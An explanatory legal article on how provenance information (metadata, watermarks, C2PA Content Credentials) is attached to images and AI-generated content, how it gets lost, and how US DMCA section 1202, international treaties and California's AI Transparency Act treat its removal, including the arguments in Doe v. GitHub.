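# Legal protection against stripping provenance information from images and AI-generated content

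## How source information is attached to images, how it is lost, and what section 1202 says

Provenance information is information attached to content that identifies who or what made it, when, and how it changed afterwards. Examples include a photographer's name inside an image file, a news agency's logo printed across a picture, and a signed record that an AI system generated an image. Much of this information disappears before a picture reaches its viewers. "Stripping" refers both to people removing it to hide where a picture came from and to software dropping it while resizing or compressing a file.

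Whether the law forbids stripping depends on the country, the kind of information and what the person removing it knows. In the United States, the main rule is section 1202 of the copyright statute, enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It protects copyright management information (CMI), such as a work's title, author, owner and terms of use, when that information accompanies copies of the work. Many other countries have similar rules. For years few people used section 1202. Crusey, in the law journal article *Section 1202(b) and AI*, counted judicial opinions in 196 suits under its removal clause before 2015, compared with at least 330 opinions between 2020 and 2024. Suits against AI developers account for part of the recent growth. Separate, newer laws in places including the European Union and California require AI-generated content to carry labels or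 machine-readable marks.

### Four ways to attach provenance information

A digital image file consists of pixels, which make up the picture, and headers, which hold data that software reads but does not display as part of the picture. What can happen to provenance information depends mostly on whether it is stored in the pixels or the headers.

Ordinary metadata sits in the image file's headers. The camera writes some of it in Exif, a format that almost all digital cameras support. According to the Library of Congress' *Exchangeable Image File Format (Exif) Family*, Exif metadata includes camera settings, date and time, location and copyright details. Photographers and picture agencies add more, usually in fields defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a body of news agencies, publishers and software vendors. The IPTC fields include Creator, Credit Line, Copyright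 Notice and Rights Usage Terms, as well as a Data Mining field in which an owner can prohibit the use of the image for AI training. Anyone with common photo software can read these fields, and since 2018 Google Images has shown searchers a picture's creator, credit line and copyright notice if it has them. The fields carry no signature, and anyone can change them, even in many files at once with a script.

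The same standard has fields for AI-generated images. The Digital Source Type field can record that a trained model made the picture, and in 2025 IPTC added four more fields, for the AI system, its version, the prompt and the name of the person who wrote the prompt. According to the user note for the last field, that person "should not be considered as the image creator". IPTC's guide recommends leaving the Creator field blank for such images, because in many countries the creator's name is linked to ownership of intellectual property, and early legal decisions have found that AI-generated images do not give rise to intellectual property.

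A visible watermark is a name, a logo or a label such as "AI-generated" embedded in the pixels of the picture. Any viewer can read it without special software. It holds very little information and spoils the picture to some degree, so photographers often use it only on previews and samples.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to an image's pixels that are too slight for people to notice. It encodes a short message, typically an identifying number or a pointer to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Reading the message requires a detector for that particular watermarking method. Some methods are open source and others are proprietary, so an image can carry a watermark that most of its viewers cannot detect.

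Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are the most elaborate of the four. C2PA is a consortium of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. A Content Credential is a package of data, usually inside the image file, with three components (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the image, such as that a camera created it, that someone later edited it, or that an AI system produced it from a particular prompt. A claim ties the assertions together. A digital signature identifies the signer and makes any later tampering with the package detectable.

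Every credential must also contain a "hard binding", a hash that links it to one particular file. A hash is a short code that software computes from the file's contents. If the contents change, the code changes too, and the credential no longer matches. Since version 2.2 of the standard, from May 2025, a signer may leave the ordinary metadata out of this computation, in which case the hash does not detect changes to the IPTC fields.

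Anyone with a compatible viewer can check a credential. The check shows that the record is intact and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers, but not that the statements in the record are true. A credential can hold the kind of information found in IPTC fields, but its signature normally comes from a camera or a program rather than a person. In the version history of its specification, C2PA explains that since January 2024 the term "actor" no longer represents people or organisations, and that the standard's default trust list is for certificates issued to hardware and software. The standard is widely used, and C2PA (2026) reported live applications by more than 6,000 members and affiliates.

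### What ordinary processing does to them

Three everyday operations cause much of the unintended loss of source information. Re-encoding saves the picture again in compressed form, as websites do to make pages load faster. Cropping cuts away part of the picture. A screenshot makes a new image of whatever the screen displays.

| | Re-encoding | Cropping | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata | Survives only if the software copies the headers | Survives only if the software copies the headers | Lost |
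| Visible watermark | Survives | Lost if it lies in the part cut away | Survives if it is on the screen |
| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives a small crop | Depends on the method |
| Content Credentials | Invalid or lost, unless the software writes a new credential | Invalid or lost, unless the software writes a new credential | Lost |

Metadata is easily lost because nothing ties it to the pixels. A program that resizes an image creates a new file, and the program's designers decide whether to copy the old metadata into it. Two image-processing plugins for the same website software can differ in whether they do. IPTC warns website administrators that their content management systems may be deleting metadata to save a few bytes of bandwidth, and that this may be illegal in some countries. Social media platforms have long dropped metadata fields too, as IPTC reported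 in 2016 after testing 15 sites. Some platforms also overwrite them. According to IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata*, Facebook put its own values into the Instructions and Job ID fields without publicly documenting their purpose.

Cropping does not itself change a name in a file's header, but it can make other metadata wrong. IPTC metadata can mark a region of a picture and attach a person's name or a copyright notice to it. If the cropping software does not recalculate the region's coordinates, the name or notice ends up attached to a different part of the picture.

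Software that does not recognise Content Credentials may discard them with the rest of the headers. It may also keep them but change the pixels, which breaks the hard binding even if the change is invisible. C2PA acknowledges that platforms without support for the standard "routinely" remove or corrupt credentials during distribution. Editing software that supports the standard can continue the image's history by writing a new credential for the edited version and listing the previous image as its parent.

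C2PA lets signers make lost credentials recoverable by storing a copy in an online repository and adding an invisible watermark to the image that points to it. If the embedded credential is lost, software can read the watermark and retrieve the copy. A fingerprint, which is a code computed from the image's general appearance, can serve the same purpose without altering the image. Near-duplicates produce nearly the same code, but different images sometimes do too, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results of a fingerprint search. The system is optional, and it works only if someone runs the repository and the viewer's software can find it. In 2025, C2PA still described a decentralised way of finding the right repository as an open question.

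How much damage a watermark or fingerprint withstands varies by method. According to imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings*, an anonymous technical guide, both should survive re-encoding and typically a 10% crop, either of which breaks the hard binding. According to the same guide, neither is likely to survive heavy editing or an attack that runs the image through a generative model to produce a clean version. These are rules of thumb from a weak source, but they fit how the techniques work.

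### Why Congress passed section 1202

Section 1202 is older than most of this technology. It dates from the years when the internet first made perfect copies cheap and easy to spread. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) explains that once a copy circulated without its CMI, later users could not know what the author permitted, and some would infringe without meaning to. In 1995 a working group of the Clinton administration proposed legal protection for CMI, which it called "a kind of license plate for a work on the information superhighway". A bill based on the proposal stalled, largely over the separate question of whether internet providers should be liable for their users' infringements. Congress revived the effort when the United States had to implement a 1996 copyright treaty that required such protection, and the protection became law as part of the DMCA in 1998.

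Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, gave a congressional subcommittee two reasons for the removal clause. According to Crusey's summary in *Copyright Management Information, 1202(b), and AI*, she said the clause would make CMI more reliable, which would help copyright law work in practice, and would prevent infringements that removal makes more likely. Congress did not require anyone to attach CMI. A Senate committee report described the protection as available to authors who choose to include CMI, in digital form or otherwise.

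### Section 1202, clause by clause

Section 1202 has five subsections, and its official text is in *Title 17* of the U.S. Code. Congress last amended it in 1999, to correct one word.

Subsection (a) forbids anyone to provide false CMI, distribute it or import it for distribution if they do so "knowingly and with the intent to induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal infringement". This covers someone who puts their own name on another photographer's picture in order to sell unlicensed copies, but not someone who credits the wrong photographer by mistake.

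Subsection (b) deals with removal. It applies to conduct "without the authority of the copyright owner or the law", so a photographer who has agreed to uncredited publication has nothing to complain of. It contains three prohibitions:

1. intentionally removing or altering CMI;
2. distributing CMI, or importing it for distribution, while knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority;
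3. distributing, importing for distribution or publicly performing works or copies of works, while knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without authority.

A person can break the third prohibition by passing on copies that they know someone else has stripped of source information.

A closing phrase applies to all three. The person must know, or in a civil suit have "reasonable grounds to know", that the conduct "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" of copyright. Subsection (b) therefore has two knowledge requirements. The defendant must have removed the CMI intentionally or known that it was gone, and must also have the required knowledge about infringement. An archivist who deliberately deletes a caption from a scanned photograph, with no reason to expect that anyone will infringe as a result, meets only the first requirement. The working group's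 1995 draft lacked the second requirement and would have prohibited any knowing, unauthorised removal.

Subsection (a) sets a stricter test for intent than subsection (b). Providing false CMI is unlawful only if the person intends to help or hide infringement, whereas for removing CMI it is enough that the person knows, or in a civil suit has reason to know, that infringement will follow.

A violation of section 1202 is separate from copyright infringement, and either can occur without the other. In Bersh's examples, a person who copies a work unlawfully but leaves its copyright management information (CMI) intact may be liable for infringement but not under section 1202. A person who has a license to copy the work but removes the CMI may be liable under section 1202 but not for infringement.

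Subsection (c) defines CMI. The information must be "conveyed in connection with" copies, performances or displays of a work, and it must belong to one of eight categories. Five of them matter for still images:

- the title and other information identifying the work;
- the name of the author, and other information identifying the author;
- the name of the copyright owner, and other information identifying the owner;
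- the terms and conditions for using the work;
- numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of this information.

Two more categories cover performers and the credited writers and directors of films. The last category allows the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, to add others by regulation. The definition excludes personal information about the users of a work.

Several of the IPTC fields correspond closely to this list. Creator holds the author's name, Copyright Notice holds the owner's name, and Rights Usage Terms holds the conditions of use. The list has no obvious place for other provenance information, such as the date of a photograph, the camera's settings, the history of edits or the fact that an AI system produced the image. Its wording also presupposes a "work" for the information to describe.

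Early court decisions disagreed about how broadly to read the definition of CMI. *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, decided in California in 1999, was the first case to test the removal clause. A search engine had displayed small versions of a photographer's pictures without the accompanying information. The photographer lost, partly because the information had not been in the images themselves, and partly because the small versions linked to the full-size pictures and the name of the site they came from. In 2006 a New Jersey court went further in *IQ Group v. Wiesner Publishing*, holding that CMI meant only information that functions as part of an automated system for protecting or managing copyrights. It refused to protect a company logo and a link to copyright notices in an emailed advertisement. A California court followed that reading in 2007 and denied protection to a name and copyright symbol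 on the edge of a printed fabric. Other courts rejected it, including a New York court in *Agence France Presse v. Morel* in 2011, and several pointed out that the statute contains no such limit. The statute covers information "including in digital form", a phrase that makes little sense if only digital systems count.

Subsections (d) and (e) contain the exceptions. Subsection (d) exempts authorised law enforcement, intelligence and government security work. Subsection (e) protects broadcasters, cable systems and their programme suppliers from liability for removing CMI in some circumstances, if they do not intend to aid infringement. An analog broadcaster, for example, is not liable if keeping the CMI is not technically feasible or would cause undue financial hardship. For digital transmissions, the exceptions depend on industry standards and on whether sending the information would visibly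 or audibly degrade the signal. Section 1202 has no equivalent exception for websites and online platforms.

### Remedies and penalties

Section 1203 allows "any person injured by a violation" to sue in federal court. The court can order the defendant to stop, impound devices or products involved in the violation and, in a final judgment, order their modification or destruction. It can also award legal costs and attorney's fees. A successful plaintiff can choose either actual losses plus any profits the violator made from the violation, or statutory damages, which the court sets between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation without requiring proof of loss.

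The court may award up to three times the damages it otherwise would against a person who violates the DMCA's CMI or anti-circumvention rules again within three years of a judgment. It may reduce or waive damages if violators prove that they did not know and had no reason to believe that they were breaking the law. It must waive damages for nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters that prove the same.

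Section 1204 makes it a crime to violate section 1202 wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the maximums double for later offences. Prosecutors have five years to bring a case. The criminal provisions do not apply to nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions or public broadcasters.

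### Four test cases

Four invented cases show where these rules, and the newer laws on AI content, are hard to apply. Three involve the same picture of lightning over a harbour, taken by a freelance photographer. Her name is in the file's Creator and Copyright Notice fields, and her licence terms are in the Rights Usage Terms field. Her name also appears in a credit line beneath the picture on her website. The picture has no watermark.

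In case A, the photographer uploads the file to a social media platform. The platform's software resizes and compresses every picture it receives and writes a new file without any of the original metadata. The platform shows the new file to its users, who can download it. No employee has looked at the picture or made any decision about it.

In case B, a company that assembles AI training data copies the picture from the photographer's website without asking her. Its software keeps the pixels and a one-line description of the scene but discards the credit line, copyright notice and licence terms, as it does for every other picture in the collection. The company then supplies the dataset to a developer of image generators.

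In case C, that developer has trained a model on the dataset. A user asks the model for a picture of lightning over a harbour at night. The output nearly matches the photographer's picture, with the same boats in the same positions and the same fork of lightning, but the clouds and the reflections in the water differ slightly. It does not include her name or any other credit.

In case D, a user types a short prompt into an image generator and receives a realistic picture of a flooded street. No person drew or edited any part of it. The generator puts a small "AI-generated" label in one corner and attaches a Content Credential that identifies the AI system. The Creator field is blank. The user crops out the label, saves a copy without the credential and posts the picture online with nothing to indicate that AI made it.

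## Two views of how far copyright law protects credit and source information

Lawyers disagree about how far section 1202 should apply to conduct like that in case B, where a company discarded a photographer's credit line, copyright notice and licence terms. On the broad view, Congress wanted names and licence terms to stay with works as they circulate, so removing them can be unlawful even when the copying is lawful. On the narrow view, the section only supplements the ban on copyright infringement, and people who use works lawfully should not be liable under it.

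Both sides have argued their views at length in *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit about computer code. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, a website that stores code, along with its owner Microsoft and the AI developer OpenAI. The programmers had published their code under open-source licences, which let anyone use it but generally require copies to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text. They allege that the companies stripped this information and used the code to train Copilot, an AI coding assistant that sometimes reproduces it without credit. They did not sue for infringement. In 2024 a California judge dismissed their section 1202 claims because Copilot's versions were not identical to the originals. The programmers appealed. Authors' groups, trade associations and law professors filed amicus briefs (advice to the court from outside the case) in 2025, and the appeals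 court heard argument in February 2026.

### The broad view

Section 1202(b) forbids removing "any" CMI and does not contain the word "identical". Joseph Saveri and the programmers' other lawyers relied heavily on this wording in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025). They argued that if the law protected only identical copies, wrongdoers could remove CMI with impunity by making one cosmetic change. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and three publishers' associations supported them in a joint brief. According to News/Media Alliance, one of the three, an identicality requirement would add language to the statute that Congress chose not to include. STM, which represents scientific, technical and medical publishers, stressed that text is easy to alter or pirate in part.

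In passages of the joint brief that appear in MediaPost's *Sacred Copyrights*, the authors and publishers also pointed out that a work can infringe copyright if it is "substantially similar" to another, and argued that Congress set no stricter test for CMI. This argument is weaker than the one from the wording. Copyright gives owners some control over works that resemble theirs, but section 1202(b) concerns information that someone has removed, and a lookalike made from scratch never had any to remove.

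Supporters of the broad view can also point to a 1998 Senate committee report, which listed "indicating attribution, creation and ownership" among CMI's intended functions, along with licensing and tracking uses. Crusey notes that Congress also acted on the premise that removing CMI makes infringement easier. Removal can also hide past copying, because a photographer who searches for her name will not find a copy without it. The programmers' lawyers therefore described the section as preventive in *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025). They argued that the violation is complete on removal, and that making owners prove an actual infringement would defeat the section's purpose.

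*Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group*, decided by a federal appeals court in Philadelphia in 2011, is an important precedent for photographers. Peter Murphy had photographed two radio hosts for the magazine *New Jersey Monthly*, which printed his name beside the picture. Someone at the hosts' station scanned the picture without the credit and put it on the station's website, and the station invited listeners to submit altered versions. The station argued that a printed credit was not CMI because it played no part in an automated system for managing copyrights, the same reading that a New Jersey court had adopted in *IQ Group*. The appeals court rejected this reading because the statute lists the author's name as a type of CMI, and it made no difference whether the name was in print or in a file.

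*Murphy* established that an ordinary photo credit can be CMI. It did not settle how closely a copy must match the original, since the station had scanned the photograph itself. Later in the same case, in 2015, the trial court went further in the photographer's favour. As Bersh notes, it held that fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research, does not rule out liability under section 1202. The court reasoned that a defendant whose own use is fair may still have intended to help someone else infringe.

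### What 1,000 stripped photographs could cost

If a court counts one violation per photograph, statutory damages under section 1202 have a higher minimum but a lower maximum than those for ordinary infringement. A company that strips the credits from 1,000 photographs would owe between $2.5 million and $25 million, at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. For ordinary infringement of 1,000 registered works, it would owe between $750,000 and $30 million, or up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful.

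If the company distributes the photographs repeatedly, its damages under section 1202 can increase because they depend on the number of violations, while statutory damages for infringement depend on the number of works. If the company sends all 1,000 stripped photographs to ten customers, and a court counts each photograph in each delivery as a violation, the section 1202 range for the 10,000 violations is $25 million to $250 million.

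Courts have sometimes multiplied damages in this way. Two technology-industry groups, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), give an example in *Brief of Amici Curiae Chamber of Progress* (2025). In 2018 a Texas court awarded $2,500 for each of 11,516 marketing emails containing material stripped of its CMI, a total of $28.79 million, although the case involved only 11 works. The groups describe this as nearly 100 times the maximum for infringement, based on the ordinary maximum of $30,000 per work, or $330,000 in all. The award was about 17 times the maximum for wilful infringement, which would have been $1.65 million.

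These sums may make a lawsuit affordable for a photographer, since the licence fee for one picture on a website can be far less than a lawyer costs. Owners also cannot claim statutory damages or attorney's fees for infringement that began before they registered the work. Section 1202 has no equivalent rule, and at least some courts allow claims under it for unregistered works.

Defendants think the same features make even a weak claim dangerous to fight. According to Crusey, the plaintiffs in many of the AI lawsuits allege removal from millions of works, which could lead to awards in the billions of dollars. One million violations at the minimum rate would total $2.5 billion. Chamber of Progress and CCIA expect plaintiffs to argue that every output of an AI model is a separate violation, and the leading services answer hundreds of millions of queries a day.

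### The narrow view

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, also supported the companies. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) describes section 1202 as a "backstop" for traditional copyright. The two groups rely on the section's requirement of knowledge about infringement and on its words "without the authority of the copyright owner or the law". They argue that because the law authorises fair use, it also authorises fair users to leave out CMI. A California judge reached a similar conclusion in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025, finding it implausible that Congress would excuse fair users from infringement but hold them liable for removing "some boilerplate". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2015 ruling in *Murphy*.

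Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit with more than 3,000 members who want to share their work widely, bases its argument on the word "copies". The statute defines CMI as information conveyed with copies of a work, and a copy is a particular object or file. It argues that removing CMI therefore means taking it off such a copy, so someone who makes a new work and never puts the earlier author's name on it has not removed any CMI.

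The group argues that section 1202(b) should apply, for example, when someone unlawfully distributes an image with the copyright information cropped out but most of the picture intact. In its view, the section should not apply when a second artist revises a commissioned image, because the revised image is a new adaptation. Nor should it apply when someone edits and reprints a picture of a politician to criticise the politician's views, because that use is lawful even if the person deliberately removed the credit.

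Authors Alliance also argues that a duty to add credit could mislead people. A novelist's name on fan fiction may suggest that the novelist approved it, and some authors want no connection with such work. The same could happen with pictures. A photographer may not want her name on a stranger's heavily altered version of her photograph, and a viewer who saw her name might ask the wrong person for a licence.

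Chamber of Progress and CCIA are more concerned with everyday editing. People make memes by cropping and altering pictures, and journalists use screenshots and parts of photographs. The groups cite several section 1202 suits over photographs in memes. EFF and Public Knowledge list four uses that courts have held to be fair but that could, in their view, have led to section 1202 claims without an identicality requirement:

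- a company's reverse engineering of Sega game cartridges;
- search engines' display of small versions of pictures;
- a band's use of street art in a video;
- a school choir's rearrangement of a song.

The first two examples do little to support that requirement. A search thumbnail shows the whole picture at a smaller size, and reverse engineering can involve exact copying of code. Those defendants would have had to rely on fair use or the knowledge requirements anyway.

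EFF and Public Knowledge accept that most fair users would eventually win, but worry about the cost of litigation. Fair use and the defendant's state of mind often depend on evidence that a court examines only after months or years, whereas a judge can compare two works at the start and dismiss a claim if they differ. The two groups argue that without this early comparison, defendants will pay to settle bad claims. They discuss one law firm that filed about 2,500 copyright suits in little more than four years, many of them without merit. Chamber of Progress and CCIA give the example of Design Basics, which owns thousands of house plans and has brought more than 100 infringement suits. It later added section 1202 claims against builders whose plans resembled its own. Much of this evidence concerns ordinary infringement suits. It shows that large statutory damages attract abusive claims, but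 not how often people abuse section 1202.

The broad definition of CMI adds to the risk. In a separate appeal, a newspaper publisher argued that web addresses are CMI. EFF, two library associations and other groups opposed this reading in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, American Library Association* (2026), warning that it could create "ruinous legal risk" for ordinary people who embed material from other websites.

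### What *Dastar* adds

EFF and Public Knowledge also cite *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut it to a little over half its length and sold the result under its own name without crediting the original. Because Fox no longer had a copyright to enforce, it sued under trademark law, which forbids false statements about the "origin" of goods.

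The Court ruled against Fox on this claim. It held that the origin of a videotape is the company that produced the tape, not the author of what is on it. Otherwise, trademark law would give authors a right to credit that outlasted their copyright, even though anyone may copy a work without naming its author once the copyright expires. The Court added that Congress has been much more specific when it has wanted to create rights of this kind, as in a 1990 statute that gives artists a right to claim authorship of certain paintings, sculptures and exhibition photographs. EFF and Public Knowledge conclude from this that courts should not find a general right of attribution in a statute that does not plainly create one.

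*Dastar* gives the narrow view limited support. It interpreted a trademark statute that does not mention authors, whereas section 1202 expressly protects the author's name. A supporter of the broad view can reply that section 1202 contains the specific language the Court asked for. The decision is more helpful to someone who makes a new work without crediting an older one than to someone who deletes a name from an existing file.

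### How the sides answer each other

The programmers' lawyers deny that they want a general right of attribution. In their reply brief, they agree that section 1202 does not require anyone to add CMI to a new work. They say that writing a romance inspired by the *Twilight* vampire novels would not violate the section, but that obtaining the author's manuscript, deleting the title page and then rewriting the text could. They also argue that a thief who tears the copyright page and last chapter out of a stolen book before selling it has still removed the CMI, even though the chapter is missing too.

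Their opponents do not defend strict identicality. Authors Alliance would include near-exact copies and large excerpts, and points out that an e-book without its title page is not identical to the complete e-book. Intellectual property law professors filed a brief supporting the companies in July 2025, according to the list in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The programmers' lawyers say that the professors, GitHub and OpenAI all accept that superficial changes do not rule out liability. This answers the objection about one cosmetic change, but it also means judges can no longer dismiss claims merely by checking whether two works match, and quick dismissal was the rule's main practical attraction.

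After these concessions, the two sides are closer than they sound. They still disagree about proof when nobody outside the company can see whether it deleted anything, and about people who deleted CMI but used the work lawfully. For example, if a critic crops the credit from the lightning photograph and publishes the picture in a review that counts as fair use, the critic is safe on the narrow view but could be liable on the broad view if they had reason to know that the missing credit would help readers infringe. The statute's wording seems to favour the broad view where someone deletes a name from an existing copy, and the narrow view where someone makes a new picture without adding a name. It does not settle whether fair use counts as "authority of the law".

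### Bersh's proposal for language models

Bersh agrees with the narrow side that section 1202 threatens useful technology, but does not think the section's wording avoids the problem. Bersh argues that, on a plain reading, training large language models is incompatible with section 1202(b) because it separates works from their CMI. Attributing an output to particular training works is still technically difficult, and a list of hundreds of thousands of contributing works would not help a user.

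Bersh therefore proposes that courts adopt an identicality requirement for section 1202 claims against language models. Developers would be liable only for outputs that exactly match training data, since Bersh argues that removal is clear and technically avoidable in those cases. Bersh models the requirement on the exception for broadcasters, which takes account of technical limits and financial hardship. Bersh also wants courts to decide whether AI training is fair use, rather than let section 1202 make that question irrelevant.

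Bersh's proposal gives owners less than the broad view does, because near copies would not count. It also differs from the narrow view of EFF and Authors Alliance, who argue that the limits are already in the statute and protect everyone, including people who make memes. Bersh's rule covers one technology and requires an exact match, which is stricter than the test Authors Alliance supports.

A weakness in the comparison with broadcasters is that Congress wrote their exception itself, for named industries and on set conditions. A court that created one for language models would be doing Congress's job. An exact-match rule would also bring back the problem of cosmetic changes. The programmers allege that Copilot's small variations are deliberate and help conceal copying. If courts extended the rule to image generators, the photographer in case C would lose because the clouds and reflections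 differ slightly.

### The international treaty, the EU and the UK

The 1996 Copyright Treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, led Congress to pass section 1202. Article 12 of the treaty requires countries to protect "rights management information", which is roughly what US law calls CMI. The EU did so in Article 7 of its 2001 copyright directive, and the UK did so in 2003 by adding section 296ZG to its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988.

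| | Information covered | Infringement that the removal must aid or conceal | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1202(b) | CMI, "including in digital form" | Of any right in the US copyright statute | Actual losses and profits, or $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
| WIPO treaty, Article 12 | Electronic information only | Of any right that the treaty or the Berne Convention covers | Each country decides, but they must be adequate and effective |
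| EU directive, Article 7 | Electronic information from rightholders | Of copyright, related rights or the EU's database right | Each member state decides |
| UK, section 296ZG | Electronic information from the copyright owner or another holder of rights | Of copyright, with parallel rules for performances and databases | The same as for copyright infringement, with no fixed sum per violation |

All four texts require the person to act knowingly and also to know, or have reason to know, that the act will aid or conceal infringement. None of them makes leaving out an author's name unlawful by itself.

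The US law is the broadest in one important respect, because the other three texts protect only electronic information. A credit printed in a magazine, like Peter Murphy's, would probably fall outside them. The EU and UK texts also require the information to come from a rightholder, which could exclude data that a camera maker or an AI company adds on its own behalf.

The other texts are broader in some ways. Each covers communicating a stripped work to the public, which includes showing it on a website. The third prohibition in section 1202(b) covers distribution and public performance but does not mention public display, the usual US copyright term for showing a still picture. The treaty may also protect credit more broadly. It refers to rights under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright agreement, which include an author's right to claim authorship. On one reading, countries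 must therefore act against removal that helps someone deny an author credit, even if no unlawful copying follows. The EU directive leaves such "moral rights" to national law, and section 296ZG refers only to copyright infringement, which UK law treats separately from infringement of moral rights.

European authors can rely on those separate rights for credit, but the rights have limits. In the UK, authors must assert the right to be named before they can enforce it. The right also does not cover computer programs, so it would not have helped the GitHub programmers. These limits give some support to Authors Alliance's claim that a very broad reading of section 1202 would impose stricter attribution duties than countries with moral rights do, without those countries' exceptions.

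News/Media Alliance and STM argued that an identicality requirement would conflict with the treaty. Article 12 contains no such requirement, but it protects information only when it is attached to "a copy of a work" or appears when someone communicates the work to the public. It does not specify how much a copy can change before it becomes a different work, so it leaves the dispute in *GitHub* about as unresolved as the US statute does.

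## The case for laws that ban stripping provenance information directly

Even on the broad view, section 1202 covers removal only when the person removing the information knows, or has reason to know, that doing so will help copyright infringement. Supporters of a separate ban argue that this does not protect viewers. Someone looking at a realistic picture of a flood wants to know whether a camera or an AI system produced it, and the answer matters just as much if nobody owns the picture or its owner lets everyone copy it. They say the law should protect provenance information because it helps people judge what they see, without requiring proof of infringement.

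California has adopted such a rule for large online platforms, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has had a broader one since September 2025, and India adopted a narrower one in February 2026. Two bills in the US Congress would create federal rules.

### Why viewers have an interest of their own

Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's original bill, called provenance information a "nutrition list" of what went into making the content, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The comparison to a food label helps explain why copyright law is a poor fit. A shopkeeper who peels the labels off tins harms customers even if the manufacturer agreed to it. California's rule has no exception for removal with the copyright owner's authority, which Section 1202 permits even though viewers still lose the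 information.

Supporters also point to harms that have little to do with copyright. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a 2026 bill, describes a video call on which fraudsters impersonated a company's finance chief and other employees and obtained $25.6 million. It also describes a fake recording, released days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. These examples show why people want to identify fakes. They are weaker evidence for a ban on stripping, because in the committee's account nobody removed provenance information from the fakes, which may never have had any.

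Provenance information can also protect real pictures. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's earlier analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows how easy fakes are to make. A politician caught on camera can dismiss the recording as AI-generated. A signed record from the camera helps rebut that claim, but only if it is still attached when people see the recording. This is a reason to protect records on photographs as well as labels on AI images.

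Under California's plan, as the Assembly committee explains it, AI companies mark their output as artificial, camera makers mark a large share of real content as real, and platforms show these marks to the public. The plan fails if platforms delete the marks on arrival. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, made this argument in a letter to the legislature, which appears on the bill-tracking pages of CalMatters (2026), a California news organisation. Without a rule to make provenance data persist, the group wrote, labels "fail at the point of greatest exposure", when content leaves the device or service that made it and begins to circulate.

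### What California requires of AI companies

The governor signed the California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in September 2024. A 2025 act, AB 853, added duties for platforms and camera makers and postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026. On 30 September 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect, the governor signed two more amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713. SB 1000 took effect the same day and rewrote the duties of AI companies.

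| Who must comply | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that make publicly accessible AI generators | Embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and provide a free tool that reads it | 2 August 2026 for systems with over one million monthly users, 30 September 2026 for the rest |
| Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
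| Websites that offer AI generators for download | Not knowingly offer a system that omits the hidden disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a hidden disclosure and embed it by default | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale from that date |

The hidden disclosure, which the Act calls "latent", is a mark that software can read but people do not notice. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the original text of SB 942, required it to convey the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. SB 1000 added a statement of whether the system created the content or altered it. The Act does not require a disclosure in text.

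SB 1000 also removed the original Act's threshold, which had limited it to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A company no longer has to mark content that its system has changed only by a "minor modification". The full text of SB 1000 at CalMatters lists cropping, resizing, sharpening, colour changes and a few similar edits as minor modifications, so an AI tool that only brightens a photograph does not have to mark it as altered. Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029, and a company that falsely claims this exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

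SB 942 required companies to offer users the option of a visible label. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that SB 1000 eliminated this requirement. In the act's findings, legislators warned that visible and hidden information may conflict and that such conflicts damage trust. Without this requirement, California viewers depend almost entirely on hidden data and on platforms and software to read it, so it is more important that platforms do not strip the data.

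The Act also covers businesses that license an AI system from its maker. Under SB 942, the contract had to require the licensee to keep the system's ability to embed disclosures. If the maker learned that a licensee had disabled it, the maker had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. SB 1000 replaced this with a procedure of several steps:

1. The maker tells each licensee about its duties when granting the licence.
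2. If the maker knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's right to use the system or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice must fix the system or stop using it, and has 96 hours to report which it did.
4. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the licensee did neither, the maker informs the state attorney general.

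Under SB 1000, makers do not have to monitor or investigate their licensees. A maker that does not check on its licensees may therefore never have to act, and one that hears of a modified copy but cannot identify who modified it has nobody to notify. The 2027 rule for download sites partly closes this gap because it applies to the site that distributes a system rather than to its maker, but it too covers only systems that the site knows are non-compliant.

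### California's ban on stripping by large platforms

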